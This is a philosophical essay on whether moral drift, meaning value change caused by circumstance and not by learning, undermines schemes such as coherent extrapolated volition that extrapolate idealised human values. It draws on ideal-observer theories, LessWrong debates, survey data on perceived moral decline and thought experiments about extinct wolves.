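# Does moral drift undermine schemes that extrapolate idealised human values?

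## What are value-extrapolation schemes, and why might moral drift threaten them?

A value-extrapolation scheme is a procedure for working out, from what people value now, what they would value if they knew more and reflected better. Moral philosophers have used such procedures since the 1950s to explain what "good" and "right" mean. Some writers on artificial intelligence have proposed one as the goal for a machine far more capable than its makers, because the makers would probably get morality wrong if they wrote it down themselves. Both uses rely on the idea of an idealised person, a better-informed and clearer-thinking version of a real person.

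The person whose values are extrapolated grew up in a particular century, among particular neighbours, and picked up values there. Some of those values rest on mistaken beliefs, and more knowledge would correct them. Others may come from moral drift, which is change in fundamental moral values caused by circumstances rather than by learning or good argument. If reflection doesn't change drifted values, two people from different centuries could both reflect perfectly and still want different things.

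### Fred and the two boxes

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, introduced the idea with an example. Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He guesses that it is in box A and asks for that box, but the diamond is in box B. Someone who knows this would not help Fred by giving him box A.

Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute (a research group on AI), gave four reasons for saying that Fred wants box B. Fred would be disappointed on opening box A, he would later wish he had chosen B, he wanted "the box containing the diamond" all along, and he would have asked for B if he had known where the diamond was. Yudkowsky calls what Fred wants in this sense his "volition". All four reasons favour box B here, but they need not always agree. Someone could use drugs or persuasion to make Fred satisfied with an empty box without teaching him anything.

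The story also involves two kinds of value. We can treat Fred's wish for the diamond in the story as a fundamental value, because he wants the diamond for its own sake and still wants it after his beliefs are corrected. His wish for box A is a derivative value. He holds it only because he believes it serves his wish for the diamond, so he loses it as soon as he learns that this belief is false.

Moral cases are messier. In a later post on moral disagreement, Yudkowsky listed ways in which a man called Bob, who thinks abortion is wrong, could be mistaken about his own morality. Bob might have a fact wrong, such as whether a fetus is aware of the outside world. He might have formed his idea of a person while confused about consciousness, so that clearing up the confusion would change the general rules he states. Or his Christian upbringing might still be influencing his judgement without his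 noticing, even though he has rejected that influence. Idealisation would remove the influence in this last case because Bob rejects it. If he had been content with it, idealisation would have left it in place, and most people are content with most of the values they absorbed from their own century.

### Earlier versions in moral philosophy

Roderick Firth, in *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer* (1952), analysed moral claims as claims about how any ideal observer would react to an act. Such an observer knows every non-moral fact, can imagine all of them vividly, has no personal stake or passion that would bias the verdict, is consistent, and is otherwise a normal human being. Because the definition refers to any ideal observer, it gives no answer about an act if two of them could react to it differently. The word "normal" is also awkward in a definition meant for all periods, since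 what counts as normal may change.

In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt counted a person's actual desire as rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", meaning repeated and vivid exposure to all the relevant available information. "Available" information meant the science and public evidence of the person's own day, so his test can give different answers at different dates even without moral drift.

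Peter Railton, in *Moral Realism* (1986), imagined an adviser who is the actual person with full information and full powers of imagination, considering that person's situation. What is good for the actual person is what the adviser would want that person to want. Railton's account distinguishes the two because their needs differ. For example, the actual traveller may badly need a map that a fully informed traveller would not. Michael Smith, in *The Moral Problem* (1994), used a similar adviser to explain reasons for action. A person has reason to do what their fully rational self would want them to do in their actual circumstances. Smith added the strong condition that all fully rational people would converge on the same desires about what to do in given circumstances, and he accepted that without convergence there would be no such reasons.

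David Lewis, in *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989), held that something is a value if we would be disposed to value it under the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance with it. To value something, for Lewis, is to desire to desire it. He allowed that people's dispositions might differ, in which case what counts as a value would be relative to them.

Much of the discussion of Yudkowsky's proposal took place on the forum LessWrong, where a reference page lists the ideal-adviser theories of Railton and John Harsanyi among the proposal's closest academic antecedents. The page also lists reflective equilibrium, the method of John Rawls and Nelson Goodman, in which a person adjusts principles and particular judgements to each other until they fit. A separate dispute concerns whether any human mind could take in "full information" and remain the mind of the same person.

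### Coherent extrapolated volition

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is Yudkowsky's scheme for extrapolating the values of humanity as a whole. An AI would act on the wishes people would share if they knew more, thought faster and had matured further together.

The example of Fred and the diamond illustrates "knew more". "Thought faster" covers someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, but who would find a much simpler way given another week to think. "Were more the people we wished we were" covers a case in which Fred decides to kill a man called Steve and says that he is protecting others. The AI examines Fred's mind and finds that he simply hates Steve, that he believes hatred never justifies killing, and that the plan would horrify him if he felt less hatred. It concludes that Fred's volition does not include the killing. "Had grown up farther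 together" requires the extrapolation to include conversation and social influence, because Yudkowsky did not want a model of the person you would become alone in a padded cell.

The rest of the poem covers how to combine different people's wishes and how to revise the method. When humanity's future course is unpredictable, CEV should leave options open and wait for people to decide. When wishes conflict, it should weigh how strong and clear they are as well as how many people hold them, so a strong preference held by 10% of humanity might block a minor, confused one held by 60%. The extrapolation should use the desires that people want it to use. The procedure may also rewrite or replace itself if people would want that.

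Yudkowsky proposed three measures of how far an extrapolation can be trusted, and called them ad hoc:

- Spread is unpredictability. You might have a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, depending on things that are random or that nobody can compute.
- Muddle is self-contradiction. If you got the banana you would not want it, and if you did not get it you would complain.
- Distance is the difficulty of explaining the extrapolated wish to your present self. Your actual decision is ground zero. At short distance you would readily agree once you heard the explanation. At medium distance you would need long education and argument before it looked obvious. At long distance you would find the wish "blankly incomprehensible".

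All three measures start from particular people with the values and beliefs they have at a given date. Spread would detect one person's extrapolation ending in several different places, but none of the measures compares extrapolations from different centuries. The wishes of a person from 250 BC and a person from today could both extrapolate with no spread, no muddle and little distance, and still conflict.

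### Idealising people is different from forecasting them

CEV would extrapolate from individual minds rather than predict what people will value in the year 3000. When a correspondent asked Yudkowsky whether the method would treat the wishes of past and present humans as data and extend the trend, he answered that he had in mind a detailed model of each person's mind. In principle, one would add new knowledge to the model, let it think for a year, and see what its opinion would be after fifty years of growing up.

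There are good reasons not to base the scheme on a forecast of what people will come to think. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later restatement of the proposal, points out that a powerful AI would affect people's views, so the forecast would partly describe the AI's influence. Without the AI, people might spend the next thousand years modifying their own brains and accidentally leave themselves blissful and incapable of anything else. Their values should not be followed merely because they came later. The scheme therefore needs a criterion for which changes of mind count. The candidates are changes that come from learning facts, weighing more arguments, or understanding oneself better.

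Historical change in values does not by itself show that extrapolation fails. The grandchildren of a conquered people often hold the conquerors' values, but this is very weak evidence of what the grandparents would have concluded after long reflection.

Extrapolating from a present-day mind gives less protection against moral drift than it seems to. That mind already contains any earlier drift, and fifty simulated years of growing up among other people will include some history, including fashions and persuasive talkers. Yudkowsky saw part of this problem and suggested that CEV might judge some social forces not worth extrapolating, but that judgement would still come from people whom social forces had shaped.

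### Guide or truth-maker

Two people can consult the same idealised person for quite different reasons.

A moral realist thinks that moral truths don't depend on what anyone would want. She treats the idealised person as a guide, because someone well informed and calm is more likely than the rest of us to get the answer right. On this view, moral drift makes the guide less reliable but doesn't change the moral truth.

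On the other view, no moral truth exists beyond the verdict. An act is right because suitably idealised people would want it. Their verdict makes moral claims true, so it cannot be mistaken in the way a guide can. If drift changes the verdict, either it changes what is right or it shows that there are several "rights", one for each starting point.

The LessWrong page takes the truth-maker view, on which asking what is right means asking what would result from extrapolating our current way of deciding. The page fixes this standard to the dispositions people have now, so later changes in them do not alter what is right. Philosophers call this rigidification. For example, if you took a pill that made you want to kill people, killing would not become right; you would just want something other than what is right. Whether rigidification answers the worry about moral drift is a separate question.

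Yudkowsky's 2004 essay does not clearly take either side. He wrote that, in his own moral thinking, all he can do is take the reply he would give if he knew more, thought faster and so on, and "call it the right answer". That sounds as if the idealised reply is a truth-maker. But when asked about someone who disagrees with CEV's output, he replied that a CEV "has no moral authority" and that he would have no obligation to change his own opinions to match it. He defends the scheme largely on grounds of fairness. The programmers are ordinary people who deserve no larger vote than anyone else, so they should refer the question back to all of humanity. Anyone who objects that drift deprives CEV of its authority has to say which of these claims they are disputing.

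### Archimedes and the American

In *Two questions about CEV that worry me*, cousin_it, a pseudonymous LessWrong member, reported that one justification for CEV was a claim about convergence, meaning that different starting points or routes would lead to the same idealised values. On this claim, extrapolating from Archimedes of Syracuse, the mathematician of the third century BC, should give results similar to extrapolating from a twenty-first-century American. cousin_it wrote that this seems to assume that human values changed between the two mostly through progress and not drift, and asked whether there is any evidence for that beyond the fact that modern values count as good by their own standards. Almost any period's values would count as good by their own standards.

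The claim about Archimedes could hold even without assuming progress. One reply under cousin_it's post pointed out that the two men might arrive at the same values because both are human, even if they start equally far from those values or Archimedes starts nearer. On this view, it matters little whether the history between them was progress or drift.

Another commenter, Vaniver, thought that this proved too much, and asked why the inputs were needed if Archimedes, a brain-damaged murderer and a chimpanzee all lead to similar outputs. Nisan answered that the chimpanzee's output would differ, because CEV depends on what human minds have in common and chimpanzees have different minds. So the disagreement is about how much of what a person fundamentally values comes from a shared human nature and how much from a particular culture. Vladimir_Nesov took a position near one end, arguing that the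 principles people state, such as that slavery is wrong, are imperfect knowledge of their own preferences, and that the preferences themselves have changed far less than the principles. cousin_it replied that this would need pretty strong arguments, and it would, because it implies that most of what looks like moral drift in history is only change in what people know about themselves.

A weaker demand, easily confused with the claim about convergence, is that a scheme should not irretrievably warp the future. A thought experiment on Arbital considers what the ancient Greeks could have programmed into a superintelligence without doing so, as we would later see it. They might have directly ordered it to maximise glorious deaths in battle. Telling it to work out what they would want if they knew and understood more might have turned out tolerably, even if modern people would have reached a different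 result. But this test judges the outcome by modern values, and cousin_it's question applies to those values too.

The reaction of people at the starting point also cannot settle whether a change was learning or drift, because people can be shocked both by truths they have not yet learned and by changes that no amount of learning would have led them to accept. Yudkowsky imagined Americans of 1800 looking at America in 2000. He thought many would be horrified, and that most abolitionists would recoil from interracial marriage. He expected that even a very good future would contain something to shock us in the same way.

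### The argument from drift

We can now state the worry as an argument. "Route" means the order and surroundings in which the idealised person learns and reflects.

1. People's fundamental values depend on their knowledge and surroundings in ways that are not learning.
2. The output of extrapolation inherits that dependence.
3. Nothing neutral selects one starting point or one route.
4. So the output is partly arbitrary, and lacks the authority claimed for it.

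Premise (1) is mostly an empirical matter, and the evidence on it comes from the history of moral change and from surveys that compare generations and countries. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* contrasts a hunter-gatherer who cares about hunting well and becoming chief with a computer scientist who cares about proving a conjecture about a grid of simulated cells. Education, culture and circumstances largely explain which of these a person finds worth doing. But the contrast establishes premise (1) only if the two people differ in their fundamental values, and they might not. Both may want mastery and the respect of their peers, and differ only in what earns respect in their societies.

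Drift need not be random, either. TheOtherDave, another commenter under cousin_it's post, sketched a possible mechanism. Suppose people have an impulse to spend resources on themselves, which weakens as it is satisfied, and a second impulse to extend the same care to others who resemble them. As a society grew richer, its circle of moral concern would widen. The widening would be predictable and would reflect a real fact about human nature, but it would not require anyone to learn anything. A steady historical trend is therefore not enough to show progress. Premise (1) depends on whether the trend was caused by facts and arguments or by wealth.

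Thought experiments can help assess premise (2). One can keep an idealised person's powers of reasoning constant, remove a species or a piece of information from their world or change the order in which they learn things, and ask whether they would choose differently. Yudkowsky's own remarks give the premise mixed support. He wrote that the extrapolation has to climb the mountain from the foothills of your current self, which sounds as if the idealised values are meant to inherit from your current ones. He also imagined Fred as a hunter-gatherer who had never heard of AI and was educated for years until he could write the code for one, and conceded that different possible future versions of Fred would probably write different AIs.

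Yudkowsky gave reasons to expect extrapolated values to agree. Many disputes rest on factual mistakes or poor reasoning, which extrapolation would remove. Hatreds also tend to cancel out, because each group hates a different enemy, while goodwill towards everyone adds up. People could start with different values, but most of their differences would have to be ones that knowledge and reflection can resolve.

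Premise (3) is about whether there is a fair way to choose. Yudkowsky proposed one by asking what advice he would give to programmers whose values he abhorred (his example was al-Qaeda) if they honestly wanted to avoid a catastrophic mistake. He would tell them to extrapolate everyone's values, not only their own side's, and they would tell him the same. This is a serious answer to whose values to use, but it helps less with when to extrapolate them, because people who followed the same advice in 1800 would have extrapolated the values of the population of 1800. Yudkowsky also accepted that different reasonable definitions of the method might settle into different stable end states, each best by its own standard. He was content with that as long as the result was a nice place to live, though someone hoping for the right answer may be less satisfied.

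The conclusion, (4), also assumes that this kind of arbitrariness destroys authority. Whether it does depends on the theory. Smith's account of reasons requires convergence, so for him a real and lasting difference between the idealised Archimedes and the idealised American would be fatal. Lewis could accept that the two have different values and keep his theory. For anyone who uses the idealised person as a guide, drift lowers confidence in the guide, possibly only a little.

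Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is supposed to act only where people's extrapolated wishes agree. In Arbital's example, nearly everyone would want an AI to stop a runaway machine from turning them into paperclips, but people may go on disagreeing about pizza toppings, so the AI should leave that choice alone. If moral drift produces only differences as minor as those over pizza toppings, a scheme like this can still work. The problem is much more serious if drift also produces disagreement about whether slaves or animals count morally.

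## How can moral drift be told apart from moral learning?

In *Mere Christianity* (1952), C. S. Lewis recalls a man who offered the English witch trials as proof that morality changes. Lewis replied that people stopped executing witches because they stopped believing in them. If we really thought that some of our neighbours had got powers from the devil and were using them to kill people or drive them mad, he argued, we would agree that they deserved to die. He compared the change to a man who stops setting mousetraps because he thinks there are no mice in the house, which doesn't make him kinder to mice.

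On Lewis's account, the end of the witch trials was a derivative change, because people still wanted to protect their neighbours from murderers and only changed their minds about who the murderers were. In a fundamental change, the wish itself would have changed. The British Witchcraft Act of 1735 fits his account quite well, since Parliament stopped treating witchcraft as a crime and made it an offence to pretend to have magical powers.

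The example is less simple than Lewis made it, though. Britain has since abolished the death penalty, even for poisoners. If the British came to believe in witches again, their courts would imprison witches rather than hang them. So the loss of that belief may explain why the trials stopped, but not the whole difference between a judge in 1600 and a judge today.

A derivative change need not be learning, either. Europeans who came to believe falsely in the fifteenth century that witches met in secret to serve the devil also changed their derivative values. Not every fundamental change is drift, because a good argument might change what someone cares about for its own sake. To show that a change was moral drift, you have to show that it was fundamental and that neither facts nor good arguments caused it.

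There are three main ways to check:

- The facts test: would the two sides still disagree if they agreed on all the facts?
- The endorsement test: would the earlier people accept the change if someone explained to them what caused it?
- The process test: did the change come about in a way that gives reliable answers to other questions?

### Agreeing on the facts

The facts test works best when one false belief clearly supports the old practice, as with witches. It is harder to apply when the belief is already partly moral. In the comments on Yudkowsky's *Whither Moral Progress?* (2008), readers argued about Aristotle, who thought that some people are slaves by nature. One reader took this to be a factual error, since corrected. Another, Nick, answered that values have changed as well, since most people now think that no fact about a person could make it right to enslave them. They have also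 given up Aristotle's whole framework of natural purposes.

Nick's opponent then imagined a society that still believes some fact about a person would justify enslaving them, but has learned that the fact is true of nobody. This society would free its slaves without changing its fundamental values, and its laws would look the same as those of a society that had come to reject slavery on principle. A historian who knew only what the two societies did could not tell them apart, and would have to work out what each would do if the fact were true of someone, which never happens.

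The same commenter asked about Christians who once read the Bible as permitting slavery and later stopped reading it that way. This could be a moral change or a better interpretation of the text.

People also adopt factual beliefs because those beliefs are convenient. A mill owner who profits from child labour may sincerely believe that the work is good for children. If you prove him wrong, he may stop employing them, or he may find another belief that lets him continue. In the second case, the practice never depended on the false belief, so the facts test will give the wrong answer if we assume his stated reasons are his real ones.

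### The random walk

If we could set aside every derivative change, the usual evidence that the remaining changes are learning would be that they seem to have a direction. In an earlier dialogue by Yudkowsky, a character called Obert argues for moral progress by pointing to free speech, democracy and the end of slavery. *Whither Moral Progress?* adds votes for women and the end of burning cats alive as popular entertainment. Subhan, the other character in the dialogue, objects that if you measure progress only by how far the past differs from the present, even a random walk will look like steady progress.

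A simple model shows how random drift can look like a steady approach to today's moral views. It treats a society's views as a point in a space with one dimension for each issue. Every decade the point takes an independent random step, with no preferred direction. If the average squared length of a step is s², then the average squared distance between the views at decade *t* and the views at the final decade *T* is (*T* − *t*)s². This is 30s² for views from thirty decades ago and 10s² for views from ten decades ago. The distance always shrinks to zero at the present, because the present is where we measure from. With only one issue, the path may wander towards today's view and away again, but with many independent issues these wanderings mostly average out, and history looks like a smooth approach to us.

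The model also implies that views a century from now will be as far from ours, on average, as views from a century ago. Yudkowsky joked that someone who naively extended the chart of shrinking differences past the present, where the difference is zero, would predict a future even less different from the present than the present is.

The differences would shrink whether societies were learning or drifting at random, so the shrinking is not evidence for either.

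A simple theme in moral change, such as a growing circle of people who count, may not be good evidence against a random walk. A LessWrong commenter called orthonormal, writing under cousin_it's post about Archimedes, suspected that this inference commits the Texas sharpshooter fallacy, the mistake of firing at a barn and then painting the target around the holes. Values are complicated, so whatever direction they drifted in, some simple description would fit, and people at the end of the path would find that description appealing.

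Sebastian, a commenter on Yudkowsky's post, suggested counting how often moral judgements that changed long ago have been reversed since. A random walk should reverse more often than a process with a direction, even a noisy one. The idea is sensible, but another commenter objected that people may avoid returning to views that their society has already rejected. Moral change would then show few reversals even if it had no overall direction.

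### Two societies and a survey

Phil Goetz, another LessWrong contributor, made a similar point without statistics. He claimed that if one society moved from moral values A to B and another from B to A, both would feel they had made moral progress. They can't both be right if progress means getting closer to a single correct morality, so the feeling of progress can't be good evidence of it.

One reply to Goetz was that a society can look back and see that it has declined, for example if its members used to cooperate and now can't because nobody trusts anyone else to go first. This is true, but such a society has become worse at achieving what it values, and Goetz was talking about a change in the values themselves.

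His claim is partly about psychology, and there is good survey evidence on a closely related question. In *The Illusion of Moral Decline* (*Nature*, 2023), the psychologists Adam Mastroianni and Daniel Gilbert collected 177 questions about moral change that pollsters had put to about 220,000 Americans between 1949 and 2019. On 84% of the questions, most people answered that morality had declined. Counting polls from abroad, Mastroianni and Gilbert found this belief in at least 60 countries. In their own surveys, Americans rated people today as less kind, honest, nice and good than people in the past. Respondents attributed the decline both to individuals getting worse as they aged and to younger generations being worse than the ones they replaced.

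Mastroianni and Gilbert then checked whether the decline had happened. They found 107 questions about people's current behaviour, their own or others', that pollsters had put to Americans more than once between 1965 and 2020. For instance, pollsters asked people whether others had treated them with respect the day before. About 4.5 million people responded, and the answers barely changed over the years.

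Their explanation combines two biases. People notice bad behaviour more than good behaviour, so the present looks bad, and bad memories lose their emotional force faster than good ones, so the past looks better than it was. If this is right, people should see less decline among those they know personally, and less in the years before they were born, which they can't remember. Further surveys confirmed both predictions.

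Most people think morality has declined, so Goetz was wrong if he meant that people in general think it has improved. But the surveys were largely about conduct, and his claim was about standards. Someone can believe that strangers were more honest in 1960 and also that people then were wrong about women. Goetz is still right in the narrower sense that people who judge old values by their present values will usually prefer the present ones. This is close to a truism, so it doesn't need survey evidence.

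The survey of contemporaries could have missed an improvement in conduct if people became stricter judges at the same rate. Still, this evidence makes it hard to trust popular impressions of moral progress or decline.

### Is it circular to call a change progress?

Heck (2007), answering a question on the website AskPhilosophers, thought the circularity was harmless. Two centuries ago, few people accepted that women should have the same rights as men. Heck argued that our reasons for thinking we understand the matter better than they did are simply our many reasons for thinking that women should have equal rights.

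Karnofsky takes a similar view in his blog post *"Moral progress" vs. the simple passage of time*. He calls himself a "moral quasi-realist". He doesn't think morality is objective, but he cares what he would think of his choices after more learning and reflection, much as someone can think taste in art is subjective and still want to improve their own. By "moral progress" he means only changes that the reader considers improvements, whether because they come closer to an objective truth or because they result from better knowledge and reasoning. He expects most readers to put the growing acceptance of homosexuality in this category, and says he deeply disagrees with those who dismiss it as a random change.

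I think both answers work for someone deciding what to believe today. They help less with a value-extrapolation scheme, because a reader in 1800 could have used Karnofsky's definition and picked out different changes. A good change can also come from an unreliable process. If ideas spread mainly because they sound kind, some of the resulting changes will be good, but we shouldn't expect the next ones to be good.

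Yudkowsky first replied to Subhan that we don't regard ourselves as the peak of morality. He was unsure about the moral status of chimpanzees, and could easily imagine a future civilisation that counts them as people and condemns us for not freezing the bodies of those that died in captivity in the hope of reviving them later. He admitted that this refutes only the simplest form of the objection, since a society whose morals follow a random walk could also have doubts about chimpanzees.

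The reply is stronger for ideals that people declared before the change. On a random walk, the distance to the endpoint shrinks because we choose the endpoint afterwards. The average distance to a target fixed beforehand doesn't shrink, and if there are many issues it grows, because more directions lead away from the target than towards it. So if people name an ideal, admit that they fall short of it, and their descendants move closer to it, chance is a poor explanation. The American Declaration of Independence, for example, professed equality in 1776, long before the law granted it to most Americans. The sharpshooter problem partly remains, since people in every age profess many ideals and we remember the ones that were later adopted.

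This model also bears on a disagreement in the thread under cousin_it's post. One commenter argued that human values come from evolution, upbringing and the accumulated works of moral philosophers, and that all three contain a lot of drift. jimrandomh replied that a mixture of progress and drift is still a net improvement, unless something special about the starting point makes drift harmful. He is right if random changes are as likely to make things better as worse, and by the same amount. But if being moral means being close to a particular set of values, random steps do harm on average from almost any starting point, and progress has to be fast enough to outweigh that harm.

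Yudkowsky observed that people once had no notion of democracy as a good thing, and later they did. To answer Subhan, we would have to explain how people acquire ideals they lacked, and why these changes should go in a consistent direction.

Removing inconsistencies is one possible mechanism of moral learning. A commenter under *Whither Moral Progress?* proposed a rule against circular preferences, in which someone prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. He liked the rule because he could use it to find flaws in his ideals without assuming any particular ideal, and he thought it explained how arguments had changed his mind. But he noticed that it didn't determine which of the three preferences to reverse.

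Suppose people believe that it is wrong to make dogs suffer for profit, that pigs are no different from dogs in any way that matters, and that factory farming of pigs is fine. They could become consistent by protecting pigs, by withdrawing protection from dogs, or by deciding that there is a difference after all. Two societies could begin with the same inconsistency, both reason well, and end up with moral views further apart than before.

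### Do better methods for facts give better values?

jimrandomh's main answer to cousin_it was a version of the process test. People use many of the same methods for questions about what is the case and for questions about what ought to be done. Our factual answers have improved enormously, so we know that the methods have improved. We should therefore expect our moral answers to have improved as well.

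This is convincing for derivative values, because anyone who is better at finding out whether witches exist, or whether a medicine works, will be better at protecting people. It is less convincing for fundamental values. Astronomers can test their methods by predicting eclipses and then looking at the sky, but nobody has a comparable way to check a moral conclusion, so a method could be excellent for facts and useless for deciding what to care about. Some moral changes, such as a conquered people's adoption of its conquerors' values, also happened without anyone using the methods at all.

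In the same thread, DanArmak illustrated the difficulty with a believer who learned as a child to worship one god. The believer knows that this is why he worships it, and that if someone had exchanged him at birth with a baby from another society, he would now worship a different god. He has used factual methods to reach a correct account of his own values, but his devotion is as strong as before.

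Douglas_Knight disagreed about how real people behave. He thought that very few people really have such understanding, but that it does change the values of those who do, at least if they start in a religion that claims to be true for everyone, as Christianity does. DanArmak thought that the understanding is fairly common and that people keep it separate from their faith. Neither offered data. If an idealised person doesn't keep the two separate, Douglas_Knight's view suggests that many believers would lose their faith under idealisation, and DanArmak's view doesn't rule this out.

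I think the example is also a weaker objection to jimrandomh than it looks. Most believers worship their god because they think it exists and deserves worship, so the worship is a derivative value. If a believer would have been equally certain of another god, he has a reason to doubt that his upbringing tracks the truth, and idealisation should take that reason seriously. To challenge the process test, DanArmak needs someone whose devotion doesn't rest on a belief of this kind. For example, a woman might love the landscape she grew up in and want it to survive her, while knowing that she would have loved a different one if she had grown up elsewhere. She has made no mistake that better methods could correct. If some moral values are like this, they depend on circumstances, and improvements in science and argument won't change them.

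### Explaining where a value came from

jimrandomh also proposed a rule for discarding values. Suppose we find that a value exists only because of a historical accident and people's attachment to whatever is already established. Suppose also that any society without the value would reject it on hearing it explained. Then, he said, we should reject it too. This is close to the endorsement test, with outsiders as the judges.

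cousin_it replied that the argument proved too much. By this standard we could throw away every value with no direct link to inclusive genetic fitness (roughly, how well a person's genes spread through their descendants and relatives), and maybe even the values that have one. orthonormal asked how much would be left, and whether it would be enough to count as a volition at all. jimrandomh said that this was not what his argument implied. His rule does have the extra condition about outsiders, so a value with an accidental origin would survive if other societies found it attractive. But it's easy to think of modern values that might fail. Many past societies would probably have rejected equality between the sexes even after a patient explanation, and a strict reading of the rule would then count their rejection against it.

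Philosophers have debated a similar problem under the name of evolutionary debunking. Debunkers claim that natural selection shaped certain values in a way that leaves us no good grounds for trusting them. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, point out that these arguments support drastic revisions to human values. They think that an approach to aligning AI with human values is incomplete unless it can handle such arguments. The idealised person in a value-extrapolation scheme will know all about evolution, so the designer has to decide whether that knowledge should change what the person wants.

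If the idealised person is a guide to moral truth, we should be suspicious of a value they would hold whether or not it was correct. But if the person's values make moral claims true, it is hard to see why an accidental cause should discredit a value they still hold after learning about the cause.

Nominull, another commenter under *Whither Moral Progress?*, suggested a more even-handed version of the endorsement test, in which moral state X is an advance on moral state Y if people in both states would agree that X is better after hearing the arguments. This deals with Goetz's two societies, because A and B can't each be an advance on the other. Someone else suggested putting two societies with different moral codes in contact and counting how many people convert in each direction. That would be easier to measure, but people may convert to the morals of whichever neighbour is richer or better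 armed.

Nominull's version avoids the problem only if people change their minds because of the arguments. He allowed that it might take "the right way of thinking" to bring someone from Y round to X, and Nick asked what that was. Nick also asked whether "people" meant everybody. If it does, one stubborn person in either society can stop a change from counting as progress. Otherwise, we need a way to choose whose agreement matters.

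## Would removing a species change what an idealised person would choose?

Suppose we remove every wolf from the world, but the person we idealise still reasons as well as before. Would this person want something different?

That depends partly on why the wolves are missing. They might have died out but left behind skeletons, genomes, films and a complete description by biologists. They might also have died out without a trace, or never have evolved.

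### Three worlds without wolves

In the world with a full record, an idealised person knows nearly everything about wolves that someone in our world could know, though she has never met one. She also knows how they died out and who was responsible. She can't protect wolves, because there are none left, but she might be able to recreate them.

Real records are rarely so good. Only a few museum specimens of Japan's Honshu wolf survive, and *Societal extinction of species* (Jarić, Roll and colleagues, 2022) gives the wolf as an example of how a lack of records makes an extinct animal harder to remember. Records can also be slanted. Scotland has had no wolves for at least three hundred years, and most of the surviving medieval accounts were written by landowners, who thought they would profit from exterminating wolves (Whitehead and Hare, 2025, *A shifting baseline theory of debates over potential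 lynx and wolf reintroductions*). The shepherds and hunters who lived alongside the animals usually couldn't write. An idealised person would also have to know about this slant.

If every trace of the wolves has gone, what the idealised person knows depends on the scheme. Firth's ideal observer knows every non-moral fact, so he knows about the wolves. Brandt's test uses only the information available at the time, so its subject never hears of them. The AI in coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) could restore only what it could work out from the remaining evidence. This might be more than we expect, since people have identified extinct species of geese from ancient Egyptian paintings. Many species die out before anyone discovers them, so the subject of Brandt's test in our own world already knows nothing of a great many animals. That person can't want a particular undiscovered species back,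 but can still want people to avoid wiping out species, including those nobody has found.

If wolves had never evolved, there would be no lost fact to recover. Someone with a perfect imagination could picture a large grey dog that hunts in packs, and could choose to design it, but she could picture countless other animals too and would have no special reason to pick this one. She would have no extinction to regret or blame anyone for. If she cared about wild predators in general, she could care about the ones that did evolve.

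An idealised person could care whether people had forgotten wolves or wolves had never existed, even though the forests might look the same. In *The ethics of species extinctions*, Wienhues, Baard and colleagues discuss the philosopher Holmes Rolston's view that species are "living historical forms" and that each extinction humans cause is a "superkilling". If he is right, people who wiped out the wolves did something terrible even if everyone has forgotten it, but nobody does wrong when a species fails to evolve. An idealised person could hold Rolston's view in all three worlds. She would then judge the worlds differently because their histories differ, not because her values had changed.

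### A different choice can come from the same value

Suppose that wild wolves are worth 10 units to an idealised person, whichever world she lives in. Where wolves survive, protecting them costs 3 units, mostly for guard dogs and payments to farmers, so she protects them for a net gain of 7. Where they have died out, recreating them would cost 12, a net loss of 2, so she leaves things as they are. Her choices differ because the costs differ, but an observer who saw only the choices might conclude that she cares about wolves in one world and not in the other.

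If wolves are worth *V* and having them costs *c*, she will choose to have them when *V* is greater than *c*. She protects them at a cost of 3, so *V* is more than 3, and she refuses to recreate them at a cost of 12, so *V* is less than 12. Any value in between fits both choices. To show that the values differ, we would need something like a person with wolves who would pay 8 to keep them and a person without wolves who wouldn't pay 5 to get them back. Both would have to be choosing the same wolves with the same consequences, and we would have to check that neither had a false belief, for instance about how often wolves attack people.

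Whitehead and Hare cite figures of 34 farm animals killed per wolf each year in Norway and 0.85 in Sweden, a fortyfold difference. Norwegian farmers let their animals roam with little supervision, while Swedish farmers take more precautions. Scotland has about 6.47 million sheep, and its farmers would probably have to make expensive changes if wolves came back. So a Scottish farmer who opposes wolves may value them as much as a Swedish farmer who tolerates them.

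We also have to be careful about what the person is choosing. On Oxford's *Practical Ethics* blog, Catia Faria discussed the European lion, which people wiped out around AD 80–100. She argued that if species are valuable in themselves, we should regret losing the lion, and in some imaginable situations we would have compelling reasons to bring it back even though no person or animal would benefit. She found this so odd that she rejected the idea that species have such value.

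A commenter, Lukas, replied that he could regret an extinction without a reason to reverse it. He valued wild nature as something that exists somewhat independently of people, and he thought artificially reintroducing a species would increase human dominance over nature. He objected less to the wolves that had returned to Germany on their own. In terms of the example, a wolf that returns by itself might be worth 10 to Lukas and one from a laboratory only 1. He could then refuse to recreate wolves at a cost of 2 and still care about wild ones as much as anyone.

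### Usefulness, existence and attachment

People can value wolves because wolves are useful, because they want wolves to exist, or because they have lived with wolves and become attached to them. Removing wolves affects these reasons differently.

The wish for useful animals is a derivative value, so it changes with the facts. Some supporters of reintroducing wolves to Scotland hope they would reduce its deer population of more than a million. But Whitehead and Hare cite evidence from across Europe that human hunting has the most influence on red deer density, and that predators lowered it only where wolves, lynx and brown bears all shared a site. Someone who wanted wolves for this purpose would want them less after learning this, but she would still want fewer deer, even in a world where wolves never evolved.

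In *Existence Value, Preference Satisfaction, and the Ethics of Species Extinction*, Stabell (2019) defines existence value as the value people give to something's existence, whether or not it will ever be useful to them. His main example is deep-sea mining, which may threaten animals around hot vents on the ocean floor. Scientists know very little about many of these species, and other people know even less. We can still want them to survive, whether for our own sake, for other people's, or regardless of any effect on humans.

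Existence value therefore doesn't require acquaintance, though it does require some idea, however general, of what one wants to exist. A person who wants wild species to continue has a wish that covers wolves, even if she has never heard of them. Stabell argues that a satisfied preference can make someone better off if, among other conditions, she knows it is satisfied. In that case nobody gains from the secret survival of a forgotten species, but a person who wants it to survive regardless of human benefit still gets what she wants.

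Wienhues and colleagues describe Ronald Sandler's distinction between two kinds of value. A species has "preference value" if people actually have a preference for it, and "integral value" if valuing it follows from their core commitments. If wolves had never evolved, nobody would have a preference for wolves in particular. But someone committed to respecting wild animals would value wolves as soon as she learned about them, because she already held the fundamental value that applies to them.

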